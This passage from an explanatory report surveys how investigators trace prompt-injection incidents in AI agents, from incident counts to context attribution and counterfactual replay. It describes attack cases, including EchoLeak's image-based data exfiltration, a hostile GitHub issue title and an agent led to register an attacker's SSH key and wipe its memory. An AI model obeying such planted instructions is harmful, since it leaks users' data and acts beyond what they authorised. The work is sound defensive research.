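The missing details also make it harder to count incidents. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news about AI systems as incidents, where harm has occurred, or hazards, where it could occur. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* covers Capsule's findings about Copilot Studio and Agentforce. The monitor classifies the case as an incident because, according to its AI-generated explanation, the flaws "were exploited in practice (not just theoretical)" and data left the systems.

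The evidence suggests this was a researchers' test. The entry's summary credits Capsule with discovering the flaws, and Security Boulevard writes that they "could have allowed" attackers to leak data. Neither names a victim or an attacker. Data may well have left a system during Capsule's demonstration, but that would not be theft from a customer. By the monitor's distinction, the case looks more like a hazard.

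An earlier OECD entry, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), has the same problem. It refers to a "realized" attack, although its summary describes flaws that the researcher Johann Rehberger and others had identified and that could lead to privacy violations. A reader could count two thefts from these entries, although neither summary supports that count. If the monitor often makes this mistake, its count will rise whenever researchers publish more, even if criminal activity does not change. The OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as the organization's official views.

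Headlines may contribute to the confusion, because the monitor works from news articles. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) covers a flaw that security researchers found, as the article's description makes clear. Two days after Simonovich's disclosure, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presented that research under a headline about a "campaign" to steal data from victims.

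The monitor must also miss real thefts. An attack like EchoLeak hides its source and may look to the victim like a broken image, so the news might never report it. Tests inflate the count and unnoticed thefts reduce it, so the total could be too high or too low.

The CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, avoids one of these problems because it counts flaws rather than attacks. But it includes a flaw only if someone decides the flaw deserves an entry. According to Claw Times, Capsule called it "highly unusual" for Microsoft to assign a CVE to a prompt injection in an agent-building platform. If that is right, the catalogue leaves out many comparable flaws.

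### How common injected text is

Another approach is to look for the hostile text itself. Researchers at Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion web pages. They first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, then used the Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and then reviewed the results by hand. They needed the later stages because most initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted injections as examples.

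Much of what remained had purposes other than theft. Some website owners had hidden instructions that would change an assistant's tone as a joke, while others wanted to improve summaries of their pages, promote their businesses or keep AI agents away. Microsoft found similar commercial use, identifying more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that were meant to bias assistants' recommendations. An investigator who finds hidden instructions on a page therefore cannot assume that their author wanted data, or that the instructions caused a leak.

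Google found only a small number of injections aimed at exfiltration, and they were mostly crude. It saw no significant use of the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale. However, the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the underlying counts, so the increase does not show how common these injections are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents, a stronger claim than Google's findings on data theft support.

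The scan also measured only attempts, because an archived page does not show whether any agent read it and obeyed. Google acknowledges that its method could miss unusual wording and that the archive excludes most social media. The archive also would not contain private emails, entries in a company's forms or a cloud provider's error messages, which were the entry routes for EchoLeak, Copilot Studio, Agentforce and Alibaba Cloud.

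## The view that the cause is where the hostile text entered

One view is that the cause of an incident is the place where the hostile text entered the system. This view has practical appeal because once investigators know the source, they can remove it and find out what else it affected, and developers can change the part of the system that let it in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an administrator who needs to know which file to delete from a poisoned knowledge base of hundreds of documents.

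Filters that detect injections often don't show where the hostile text entered, because they report that an input contains it without locating it. They also miss attacks. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of long inputs in which the injected text is only a small part, the best current defences failed systematically and not just in particular scenarios. Some attacks will therefore succeed, and investigators will have to trace them.

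Investigators of ordinary break-ins already work backwards from the damage. They turn a computer's audit logs into a provenance graph, which links the files, processes and network connections that affected one another, and trace those links back. According to *SherAgent* (2026), such methods stall when a link is missing. With agents, the crucial link often runs through the model, where an audit log can't record it. The log can show that a program fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not that a sentence on the page led to the email.

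Researchers look for the entry in either the trajectory log or the application's source code. The injection point is the logged tool call that retrieved the hostile content, such as the call that opened a web page. The code entry point is the function call in the source code that first brought the content in, which Cai and colleagues specify by function name, file and line number. Both can describe the same event, but they are useful for different repairs. Because an injection point is one reading of one page, the investigator knows which page to remove. A code entry point may be a line that loads every document the application uses, so a developer can add a check or a log entry there.

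Hostile text can also enter the prompt without a tool call retrieving it. In the Cline case, a line of code put the issue title into the prompt.

### Scoring passages of the model's input

Context attribution takes a bad output and the input that led to it, and scores each passage of the input by how much it contributed. One simple method is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the output becomes. But if an attacker has planted the same instruction twice, removing either copy changes little. Another simple method is to give the model each passage on its own, which fails when passages work only in combination. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from one passage in which Alice is taller than Bob and another in which Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither passage supports the conclusion alone.

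The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, handles both situations. To compute it, a researcher adds the passages to the input one at a time, in random order. If *S* is the set of passages added before passage *T*, and *p*(*S*) is the probability that the model produces the output given only *S*, then adding *T* changes that probability by *p*(*S* with *T*) − *p*(*S*). The score of *T* is the average of this change over many orders. The method is slow, taking more than 70 minutes per output with 20 orders on the longest documents that Wang and colleagues tested.

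TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it starts with eight groups of 25, scores each group and keeps the five highest-scoring. It then splits these in half, scores the ten halves and keeps five again. It repeats this until each group is a single passage. Averaging over all orders can hide a passage that matters only in combination, so TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of the changes. It also runs the search with the two simpler scores and gives each passage the highest score it receives in any of the three searches.

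Wang and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values finds every responsible passage in two idealised situations: where the output appears only if all the responsible passages are present, and where it appears if and only if at least one of them is. The proof also assumes that the search looks for at least as many passages as are responsible. Real models may not fit either situation, so the test results are more informative.

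*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, later replaced most of this repeated testing with a measurement from inside the model. A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words). As it produces each new token, it gives the earlier tokens attention weights, which reflect how much each one influences the result. AttnTrace feeds the input and the bad output back into the model and averages the weights that connect them. It counts only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage, because a few tokens, often punctuation marks, carry most of the useful signal. Attention also spreads out when several passages lead to the same output, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the scores.

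Both teams used the same main tests. For prompt injection, they took documents from three collections, with average lengths of about 10,600 to 18,400 words, and cut them into 100-word passages. They chose five random places and inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. For knowledge corruption, they planted five misleading texts per question in a large database, from which the system retrieved 50 texts. Each method had to return five passages. Precision is the share of returned passages that were hostile, and recall is the share of hostile passages that the method returned.

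| Test | TracLLM: precision / recall | TracLLM: seconds per output | AttnTrace: precision / recall | AttnTrace: seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, MuSiQue | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 22 |
| Injection, NarrativeQA | 0.96 / 0.84 | 645 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 44 |
| Injection, QMSum | 0.98 / 0.77 | 359 | 0.99 / 0.78 | 19 |
| Corruption, NQ | 0.89 / 0.89 | 144 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 9 |
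| Corruption, HotpotQA | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8 |
| Corruption, MS-MARCO | 0.78 / 0.79 | 96 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 6 |

The lower recall in the injection tests is partly due to their design. Each method flags only five passages, but five copies of an instruction often make more than five passages hostile, because a copy can straddle two passages. In practice, the methods are more likely to flag too many passages. When Wang and colleagues planted a single instruction, TracLLM's recall was 0.93 but its precision was 0.24, because it still flagged five passages. An investigator who doesn't know how many hostile passages to expect will have to read several harmless ones.

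In the standard injection tests, the simple method of giving the model one passage at a time did almost as well as TracLLM and took about five seconds. But when two planted texts worked only in combination, TracLLM found 95% of the hostile passages in the injection test, while the simple method found 14%.

The tests also support the claim that removing the source removes the harm, at least for a single output. The attack on the MuSiQue documents, which used three planted instructions, worked 77% of the time. This fell to 3% after Wang and colleagues deleted the five passages that TracLLM identified. They ran a similar test on a healthcare agent whose memory contained poisoned records. TracLLM found all three poisoned records among the 50 that the agent retrieved, and deleting the five records it identified cut the main attack's success rate from 93% to zero.

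Asking the model which passages it used would be easier, but an attacker can influence the answer. On one set of corrupted databases, the precision of GPT-4o's citations fell from 0.88 to 0.50 when Wang and colleagues added a request not to cite the hostile text. The EchoLeak email, which targeted Copilot, contained the same kind of request.

Outsiders can't see the attention weights of closed models, so Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace using the weights of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead. It found 92% of the hostile passages behind GPT-5's wrong answers in an injection test. However, Llama's weights show what influenced Llama, which may differ from what influenced GPT-5. A blunt instruction like those in the tests will probably influence both models, but text tailored to one product, like the EchoLeak email, might not.

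An attacker might also try to write text that controls the model without attracting its attention. The team used an automated search to produce such text, and AttnTrace still found it in every successful attack. AttnTrace was less successful when an instruction was split into four scattered pieces, finding between 77% and 87% of them, depending on the documents. It found more when allowed to return ten passages, but over half of those passages were harmless.

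Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, proposed a method specifically for prompt injection. It splits the input into coherent segments, identifies those that contain injected instructions and then looks for the data that goes with the instructions. They report accurate results on eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade the method. Wang and colleagues object that PromptLocate can't, by design, trace false information that contains no instruction. In their test on long documents, about 93% of the tokens it marked were harmless. They suspect that the detector inside PromptLocate had not been trained on long inputs, so the result may reflect that detector more than the general approach.

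A high score also does not prove that a passage caused the output. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) distinguishes the text that explains why a bad answer had support from the smallest piece of text whose removal disrupts that answer. The two can differ, and an investigator who wants to delete the cause needs to find that smallest piece.

### Following an agent's decisions backwards

Context attribution explains one output, but an attack on an agent can involve several tool calls. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims to recover the whole attack chain as well as its source.

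In the main example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository. The release page contains a hostile instruction. The agent continues the user's task but also registers an attacker's SSH key (a login credential), reads the received emails, verifies the GitHub account and clears its working memory. The auditor starts with only the memory-clearing step. Legitimate and hostile calls alternate in the log, and the call that clears the memory takes no parameters, so no shared data connects it to the others.

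AgentTracer first keeps only the part of the log between the suspicious call and the user request before it. A language model then extracts from the agent's recorded reasoning what the agent relied on for each decision, what it meant to do and what it expected to produce or change. AgentTracer matches each decision to a successful tool call and adds a link to a graph. For example, if the agent's reasoning connects the new key to the release page, the graph will have a link from the page to the key.

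AgentTracer next identifies which links fall outside what the user authorised. A short request rarely spells this out, so the system combines it with a prepared knowledge base that covers 11 classes of operation, such as reading, deleting or sending, and describes the supporting steps normally acceptable for each class and the limits that apply. Yao and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an outside auditor. The agent may find and open the file, although the user mentioned neither step, but it may not send the summary to anyone else, or send it if the total is lower. AgentTracer checks the action, the target and any conditions, and marks a link as misaligned if it doesn't fit any part of the request.

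Content the agent reads can fill in details if the user has allowed it to. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file can supply the payee and the amount, but it can't add new tasks. This is close to Ravia's idea of a scope violation in EchoLeak.

Finally, AgentTracer starts at the suspicious call and follows the misaligned links backwards until there are no more. In the example, the trail leads from the cleared memory to the release page and reveals the attacker's key on the way. The auditor can then revoke the key and check recent activity in the repository. If the trail ends at external content, AgentTracer reports an injection with that content as the source. Otherwise it reports no injection, and the cause may be a misunderstanding or an execution error.

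Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer by running attacks from two existing benchmarks and keeping the logs of those that succeeded. They sampled 300 logs from each benchmark and mixed them with normal logs from five months of use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The normal logs contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer identified the exact injection point in 94.17% of the attacks, averaged over the two benchmarks. Its path precision, the average share of calls in a reconstructed chain that belonged to the attack, was 93.56%.

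The reconstructed chains included about 90% of the hostile calls. An auditor who relies on a chain to establish the extent of the damage could therefore miss, for example, the call that registered a key.

Normal calls outnumbered the calls in any one attack by about 3,000 to one, but the task was easier than that ratio suggests because AgentTracer receives the suspicious call at the start and can ignore most of the history. In a smaller test without this narrowing, a language model went through the full history. Accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%, but the analysis took 31% longer and used 51% more tokens.

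The tests give less assurance about incidents that have no attacker. In 100 logs without injections, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.52%) as misaligned. Another 25 links did depart from the user's request, but no attacker had caused this. The team did not run the final tracing step on these logs, so the results don't show how often AgentTracer would mistake an agent's own error for an injection. This mistake is possible because the verdict depends on where the trail ends, not on whether the page there contains an instruction. An investigator should therefore read the page before accepting the verdict.

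### From the log to the source code

AgentTracer identifies a line in a log. Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to find the corresponding place in an application's code. Finding that place is difficult because trajectory logs usually record activities such as planning or searching, not the individual function calls that carry them out.

Cai and colleagues' main example is GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that researches a question and writes a report. A user complains that one report contains false information. The model might have invented it, or someone might have manipulated a web page or poisoned the user's knowledge base. They say the log was enough to rule out every explanation except a poisoned knowledge base. That is a lot to conclude from the log, since as they describe it, it listed links to the web pages but not their text, and a page can change after a program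 reads it.

An analysis of the code then found 1,895 function calls that could have brought in untrusted content. The analyst matched distinctive messages in the log to the lines of code that print them, and excluded calls on program paths that could not reach those lines. This left 1,518 candidates. Checking one by hand meant tracing a variable back through the code and working out what the developer had intended, so checking them all would have taken hours.

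Origin shortens the search by grouping an agent's functions according to whether they receive input, plan and act, recall stored information or assemble prompts. A developer first labels the functions that deal directly with internal or external sources of information. In GPT-Researcher, these were 41 of 607 functions. Origin then follows the flow of data through the program and applies rules to infer which groups other functions belong to. The analyst can query the result for code that could carry stored information into a prompt and then into an action.

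This query returned 135 functions. The false information had appeared in a PDF, so the analyst searched the acting functions for names containing "write" and chose the one that turns a report into a PDF. Only eight functions recalled stored information. The three that seemed relevant loaded documents from a local file, a cloud file and the program's working memory. The user had said that the knowledge base was local, which pointed to the function that loaded the local file. A final query confirmed that data could flow from there to the PDF, and the call that loaded the local file was the code entry point.

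The analyst relied largely on where the text came from, but also on informative function names and the user's description. From these, the analyst identified the call that loads documents, but not the poisoned document. An investigator can identify the file if the application logged the inputs to that call. This application did not log them, so the analyst recommended doing so in future, which would help with the next incident but would not tell this user which file to delete.

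Cai and colleagues applied Origin to eight incidents in five open-source applications and found the correct code entry point each time. This took two queries in five of the incidents and four in the other three. The initial queries left between 6% and 36% of the data-flow graph to inspect. When the team gave three established code analysers the correct start and end points, the analysers confirmed the connection in one of 24 attempts.

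The results are good, but the sample is small and the attacks appear to be staged. They show that the tool can lead an analyst to the right answer, but not how often an independent analyst would reach it. The team's only user study had four participants and tested the labelling of functions, not the investigation of incidents.

One of the eight incidents shows that the apparent entry point can change as an investigator traces further back. In Quivr, an assistant that answers questions about a user's documents, an attacker's chat message was saved in the chat history, and a later answer repeated its false content. Tracing the answer back led to the function that reads the history. The analyst judged that an attacker was unlikely to have altered the database directly, searched for code that could write to it from the chat interface, and found the call that had received the attacker's message.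 An investigator who stopped at the chat history could have cleaned it, but the attacker could still have sent another message.

### What the methods miss

Yao and colleagues argue that context attribution is too narrow for agents. In their example, it might connect the release page to the cleared memory but would miss the steps in between, including the registration of the attacker's key. They also criticise counterfactual methods, which remove or replace part of the context, for producing too many possible sources. The first criticism is strong because an auditor needs the intermediate steps to contain the damage. It matters less when the harm is a single output, such as a false answer.

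Cai and colleagues object that methods based on trajectory logs identify a faulty step, agent or tool call but never the function call in the code. AgentTracer has the same limitation. This matters less to an auditor, who can revoke a key without seeing the code, than to a developer who wants to add a check and has to know where to put it.

Origin has a larger gap because it is designed for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, and excludes agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model chooses what to do next. For those agents, the code alone usually can't show which tool brought in the hostile text. It can when both the entry and the harm lie outside the part of the program that the model controls. For example, SWE-agent, a coding agent in the study, fetched a hostile GitHub issue before the model began choosing its steps and applied the resulting change after the model had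 finished. Cai and colleagues say that most existing applications have a fixed order, but Cline's triage agent chose its own steps, as many coding assistants do.

AgentTracer is better suited to agents of this kind, but only if they record their reasoning before each tool call, which some products don't do. To estimate the effect of missing records, Yao and colleagues replaced the graph of decisions with one that linked each call to the next. Accuracy in locating the injection point fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of hostile calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%. Recorded reasoning can also misrepresent why a model acted. AgentTracer guards against this by matching each stated decision to a tool call, but a match shows that the call took place without confirming the reason for it.

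The method also assumes that the attacker has not altered the logs and that the attack leads to a visible tool call. EchoLeak would fall outside its scope because the data left through an image in Copilot's answer. Context attribution could in principle find the hostile email, but only with access to the full input. In the Cline case, the hostile title pointed the agent to a script. AgentTracer could at best have traced the call that launched the script, because the script's own actions would not appear as tool calls. Yao and colleagues suggest combining AgentTracer with conventional tracing of files and network activity to cover such cases.

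They also propose an extension for memory poisoning, which would search older logs for the call that stored the hostile content. In a trial on 45 cases, it found the injection point more than 85% of the time, but they consider the sample too small to generalize from.

Correctly identifying where the hostile text entered may not show how to close the gap. As Cai and colleagues point out, the code in these incidents is not faulty in the usual sense. The hostile text arrives through a legitimate function call, but nothing checks the untrusted content. Removing the text may also come too late. Someone closed Cline's hostile issue within minutes, but if that issue was the way in, closing it did not prevent the theft.

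## The view that the cause is the decision that would have changed the outcome

On another view, the cause is the decision in the agent's run that, if made differently, would have changed the outcome. An agent can obey hostile text in one run and ignore it in the next, and the place where the text entered cannot explain the difference.

The decision that would have changed the outcome often comes before the step that carries out the harm. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with an injected instruction to break its rules and refund an order in full. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call only carried out the decision the agent had made one step earlier, though it is the obvious step to blame because it moved the money. The confirmation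 had even less to do with the loss.

Investigations of leaks can go wrong in the same way. The call that sends a file outside the company is the most likely to set off an alert, so investigators usually start there.

### Why reading the log is not enough

An investigator can guess the decisive step from the log, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that no one can tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it just by reading a finished log.

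Pakhomov and Nijkamp found an example of the problem in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs for testing safety. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, the hostile content arrived in a service response rather than a local file or similar source. But the tasks used service responses to deliver the hostile content 84.6% of the time, so the pattern may only reflect ActBench's design, rather than show that agents are especially susceptible to service responses. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between the two routes.

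Single runs can also mislead a reader. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 95 steps that AI judges had marked as the first mistake in failed coding runs. They restarted the agent many times from just before and just after each step. At 64 of the steps, the supposed mistake did not measurably lower the agent's chance of success.

In counterfactual replay, the investigator reruns the agent from a recorded step with one thing changed and checks whether the outcome changes.

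### How Causal Agent Replay works

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay (CAR), treats a run as a structural causal model, which specifies how each event depends on earlier ones. The agent's state at each step is the model's entire input. The model samples an action from a probability distribution that depends on this state, and the tool's result becomes part of the next state. The investigator supplies a function that scores the final outcome between 0 and 1. For the refund, the score could be 1 if the agent paid money it should not have and 0 otherwise.

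CAR offers five interventions. The last column of the table applies each of them to the refund example.

| Intervention | What changes at the chosen step | What it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same model decides again from the same state | Whether the agent might have refused on another try |
| Set the action | The investigator dictates the action | Whether a refusal at this step would have lasted |
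| Replace the observation | The tool returns a different result | Whether the order's details influenced the refund |
| Edit the context | The message history changes | Whether the refund depended on the injected instruction |
| Change the policy | Another model takes over from this step | Whether a different model would have refused |

After the intervention, the agent makes all its later decisions again. Those decisions are partly random, so CAR repeats the rerun many times to estimate the probability of harm. For example, if 12 of 20 reruns still ended in a refund, the estimate would be 60%. CAR gives a confidence interval with each estimate.

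Attribution starts with resampling, in which the agent decides again at one step with everything before it unchanged. The step's effect is how much this lowers the probability of harm. But the agent also repeats every later decision, so early steps look more important than they are. Suppose an agent looks up an order and then issues a refund that causes a loss. Resampling the lookup also gives the agent a second chance to refuse the refund, so the harmless lookup appears to have caused the loss.

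Shah therefore places the cause at the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. In the refund example, that step is the agent's decision to pay. Some reruns from the decision onwards should end without a refund, while nearly all reruns from the refund call should end with one, because the decision is already in the agent's history. CAR's report on this example also shows the context in which the agent decided, including the injected instruction, so the investigator can see where the hostile text was.

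The rule identifies the last real chance to avoid the harm, which may not be the step that contributed most to it. The result can also depend on the number of reruns. If repeating the decision at a late step would prevent the harm 2% of the time, there is about a two-in-three chance that 20 reruns would all end in harm, and the investigator would then choose an earlier step. Several hundred reruns would probably show that the later decision could have prevented the harm.

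The rule has a more serious problem when an injection works nearly every time. In the reproduction of the Cline flaw, the model followed the hostile title in every attempt. If an agent is that consistent, resampling from any step leads to the same harm, so no decision counts as decisive under the rule. The investigator would instead have to remove the hostile text from the context and see whether the harm disappears. That would test whether the text's entry was the cause, so the two views largely agree when an injection is reliable.

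Editing the context can also help explain why an agent obeyed. An investigator could change only the apparent source of the hostile text, for example from an email to the user's request. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a similar experiment by Chen and colleagues, which moved identical false statements between the model's own reasoning and an outside source. The rate at which models corrected the statements changed by 23 to 93 percentage points.

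Shah tested the rule on a synthetic three-step model whose middle step was pivotal by design. The rule identified that step, and resampling the later step had no significant effect. Testing against a known answer is a sensible start because a wrong attribution can look as plausible as a right one. But Shah validated CAR only on synthetic models, and a real agent may take dozens of steps that depend on one another in ways nobody has specified.

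### When two mistakes cause the harm together

Suppose an agent leaks a confidential file only if it copies the file into its notes and later sends the notes to an outsider. In the recorded run, it made both mistakes. If the agent decides again, it makes each mistake with probability 0.3, independently of the other. Shah's second synthetic model has this structure, and the total effect Shah gives, 0.91, implies the same probability.

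If the agent makes both decisions again, the leak happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The two recorded mistakes therefore raised the probability of a leak from 0.09 to 1, a total effect of 0.91.

Now suppose the investigator redraws one decision and keeps the other as recorded. The probability of a leak falls from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Either mistake gives the same result, so the two effects sum to 1.4, more than the total to be explained. The sum is too high because avoiding either mistake would have prevented the same leak, so adding the effects counts that leak twice.

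The Shapley value, which TracLLM uses to score passages of text, can divide the total between steps instead. The investigator starts with both decisions redrawn and fixes them at their recorded values one at a time. Fixing one mistake raises the probability of a leak from 0.09 to 0.3, a contribution of 0.21. Fixing the other then raises it from 0.3 to 1, a contribution of 0.7. Each mistake comes first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so each receives the average:

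(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

The two values sum to 0.91, as they should. CAR used random samples to estimate them at 0.44 and 0.45, and estimated about zero for a third step that had no influence.

CAR's usual single-step method gives another answer, because redrawing the first decision also redraws the second. The effects are then 0.91 for the first decision and 0.7 for the second. Shah's rule would select the second mistake because it is the latest step with an effect, although the leak depended equally on both mistakes.

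Shen and colleagues instead measure how much the agent's chance of success falls from just before a step to just after it. If success means avoiding the leak, the chance starts at 0.91, drops to 0.7 after the first mistake and reaches zero after the second. This avoids CAR's problem with early steps, because a harmless lookup doesn't change the chance. The falls at individual steps also add up to the total fall of 0.91.

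| Calculation | First mistake | Second mistake | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw one decision, keep the other as recorded | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Redraw one decision and everything after it | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Fall in the chance of avoiding the leak | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

All four calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on what the investigator wants to know. The Shapley value suits a review of safeguards, because preventing either mistake would have worked equally well. The falls describe the run as it happened, in which the agent still had a good chance of avoiding the leak after its first mistake. A report that gives "the effect" of a step is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the calculation.

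A practical drawback of using the Shapley value with real agents is that it requires runs in which an earlier decision changes but a later one stays fixed. Such a run may make no sense, for example because the agent would have to send notes that it never wrote in that run.

The opposite case, in which either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the leak, is also a problem. Correcting only one changes nothing, so testing corrections one at a time would identify neither as a cause. The same problem arose in *TracLLM* when an instruction was planted twice. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) deals with it by looking for minimal repairs, the smallest sets of steps that have to change for the run to succeed. It compares its results with an exhaustive search of every single step and every pair.

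### Replacing a step with a better one

CAR's resampling shows whether the same agent might have acted differently. An investigator may also want to know whether a better action would have changed the outcome. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing a step with a corrected version. A language model receives the step, the steps before it and information about the failure, and proposes three small corrections. The step's responsibility score is 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. CausalFlow keeps the successful correction that changes the least text.

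Correcting a step can expose mistakes that resampling it would miss. An agent that always misreads a certain date format will misread it in every resample, but correcting the step shows that the date mattered.

But a correction can also introduce knowledge the agent never had. Adding a note that an email is hostile might prevent a leak at almost any earlier step, but that wouldn't show that the agent made a mistake at that step. CausalFlow could have this problem because its prompt for corrections includes the right answer to the task, along with a request not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues left the answer out, the share of corrections that worked dropped by 21 percentage points on one set of web-research tasks and 6 on another, but it did not drop on arithmetic or coding.

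CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but it executed the corrected runs only for the coding tasks. For the others, a language model predicted whether the correction would have led to success, so most of the results are the model's judgments about a text. In a manual check of 60 repairs to web-research runs, reviewers confirmed about nine in ten of those they could assess.

The coding results also show why a repair rate is weak evidence about causes. CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of the failures, while a simpler method, having the model criticise and rewrite its answer, repaired 80.3%. The rewrites changed much more of the program, so they revealed less about what had been wrong with it.

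Some failed runs would also succeed on a second try without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured this in a simulated back office where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. An AI model chose one step of a failed run and one replacement action, and the original agent continued from there five times. In a placebo test, the agent repeated its own recorded action at the same step before continuing. Canale and Soulis counted only the difference in success rates between the two.

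In the placebo runs, the agent repeated its own action at a randomly chosen step and went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. CausalFlow's score has no such control. If three independent reruns each had a 27.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 62% of the time, and the score would then attribute the failure to a step that had not been improved. Canale and Soulis also removed free text from the replacement actions so that the diagnosing model could not pass advice to the agent.

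The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. But success did not always depend on changing one particular step. In one run, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Seven models corrected the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five reruns, compared with one in five under the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which worked in three of five reruns, compared with none under the placebo. Canale and Soulis say that their score measures whether an intervention works, and that one that works need not occur at the earliest cause.

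Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, similarly found that in groups of cooperating agents, several different changes could each repair the same failure. DoVer edits a plan or message at a suspected step and runs the system three times from a saved state. It treats the diagnosis as confirmed if at least two reruns succeed. Its edits led to success in about 18% of reruns on harder research tasks, 28% on easier ones and 49% on mathematics problems. On the research tasks, between 29% and 67% of tests were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction.

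*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faulty step, reruns the task with a repair designed for that fault, and takes any change in the outcome into account when it decides which step was at fault. It located errors more accurately than other methods using the same diagnosing model on all four benchmarks. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT was also tested with placebo repairs and with repairs at the wrong step, which helps to separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of trying again.

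### Failures with no decisive step

Some failures have no single decision that would have changed the outcome. Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed runs of a real coding agent and measured how its chance of success changed during each run. They called a failure a "cliff" if one drop accounted for at least half of the total loss, and "erosion" otherwise. Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. A second, weaker agent had 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion.

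The largest drop in success rate usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and 81% of the steps where it occurred only read something. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and then focused on the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 reruns started just before that step and in none of 32 started just after it. An investigator could easily miss such a search in the log because the visible errors came later.

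Finding the drop took Shen and colleagues an average of 331 reruns per failure, including some that they used only to test the AI judges. When they simulated repeating the rest of the procedure, it recovered the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. They were more confident about where the point of no return was, after which the agent had almost no chance of success. It typically came six steps after the largest drop.

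*Before the Fall* reports a similar mixture for agents that handled calendars, orders, files and email. Of 25 natural failures, replay traced 13 to a point partway through the run. Five more runs were effectively lost from the start, and seven gave unstable results. The paper argues that investigators should report such uncertainty rather than assign a root-cause step to every failure. This is good advice for incidents too. If the agent was likely to fail from the start, the explanation lies in its starting conditions, such as its instructions, tools or model.

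These experiments covered failures without an attacker, so they did not measure whether an injection produces a sharper drop. It might, because the agent abandons the user's task for the attacker's at a definite point.

### Innocent steps and dangerous reruns

Yao and colleagues expect counterfactual methods to flag too many steps as possible causes, because a step can change the outcome without being at fault. In their example, the agent would not have registered the attacker's key or cleared its memory if it had not opened the hostile release page, but the user had asked it to get the release from that site. Legitimate work in the repository could also affect the later steps.

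Shah's rule partly addresses this, because it skips early steps when a later decision could still have prevented the harm. In this example, it would probably skip the opening of the page and select a later decision. But it selects only one step for each outcome, so an investigator who asked only about the cleared memory might never learn about the key. The rule also does not establish whether the agent was authorised to take the selected step. To determine that, the investigator needs a standard of what the user allowed, which AgentTracer supplies and CAR does not.

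The view is least useful when the attack consists of a single output. In EchoLeak, Copilot leaked data by writing one answer. An investigator would learn almost nothing by establishing that this answer was the decisive step, and the useful test would be to remove the hostile email.

Rerunning an agent can also repeat the harm. Rerunning the support agent could issue a second refund, and rerunning a leak could send the data to the attacker again. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses simulated ones. Shen and colleagues ran their agents in containers without network access, and Canale and Soulis used a deterministic simulation whose state they could restore exactly. A company would need something comparable, such as an isolated copy of the mailbox and simulated outside recipients for the messages.

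Building that copy is difficult because a changed decision can lead the agent to search for a file or open a page that it didn't in the original run, so the log contains no result to return. The investigator has to invent one, and the invented result may affect the outcome. Attackers can also remove the original material, as with the deleted script in the Cline case.

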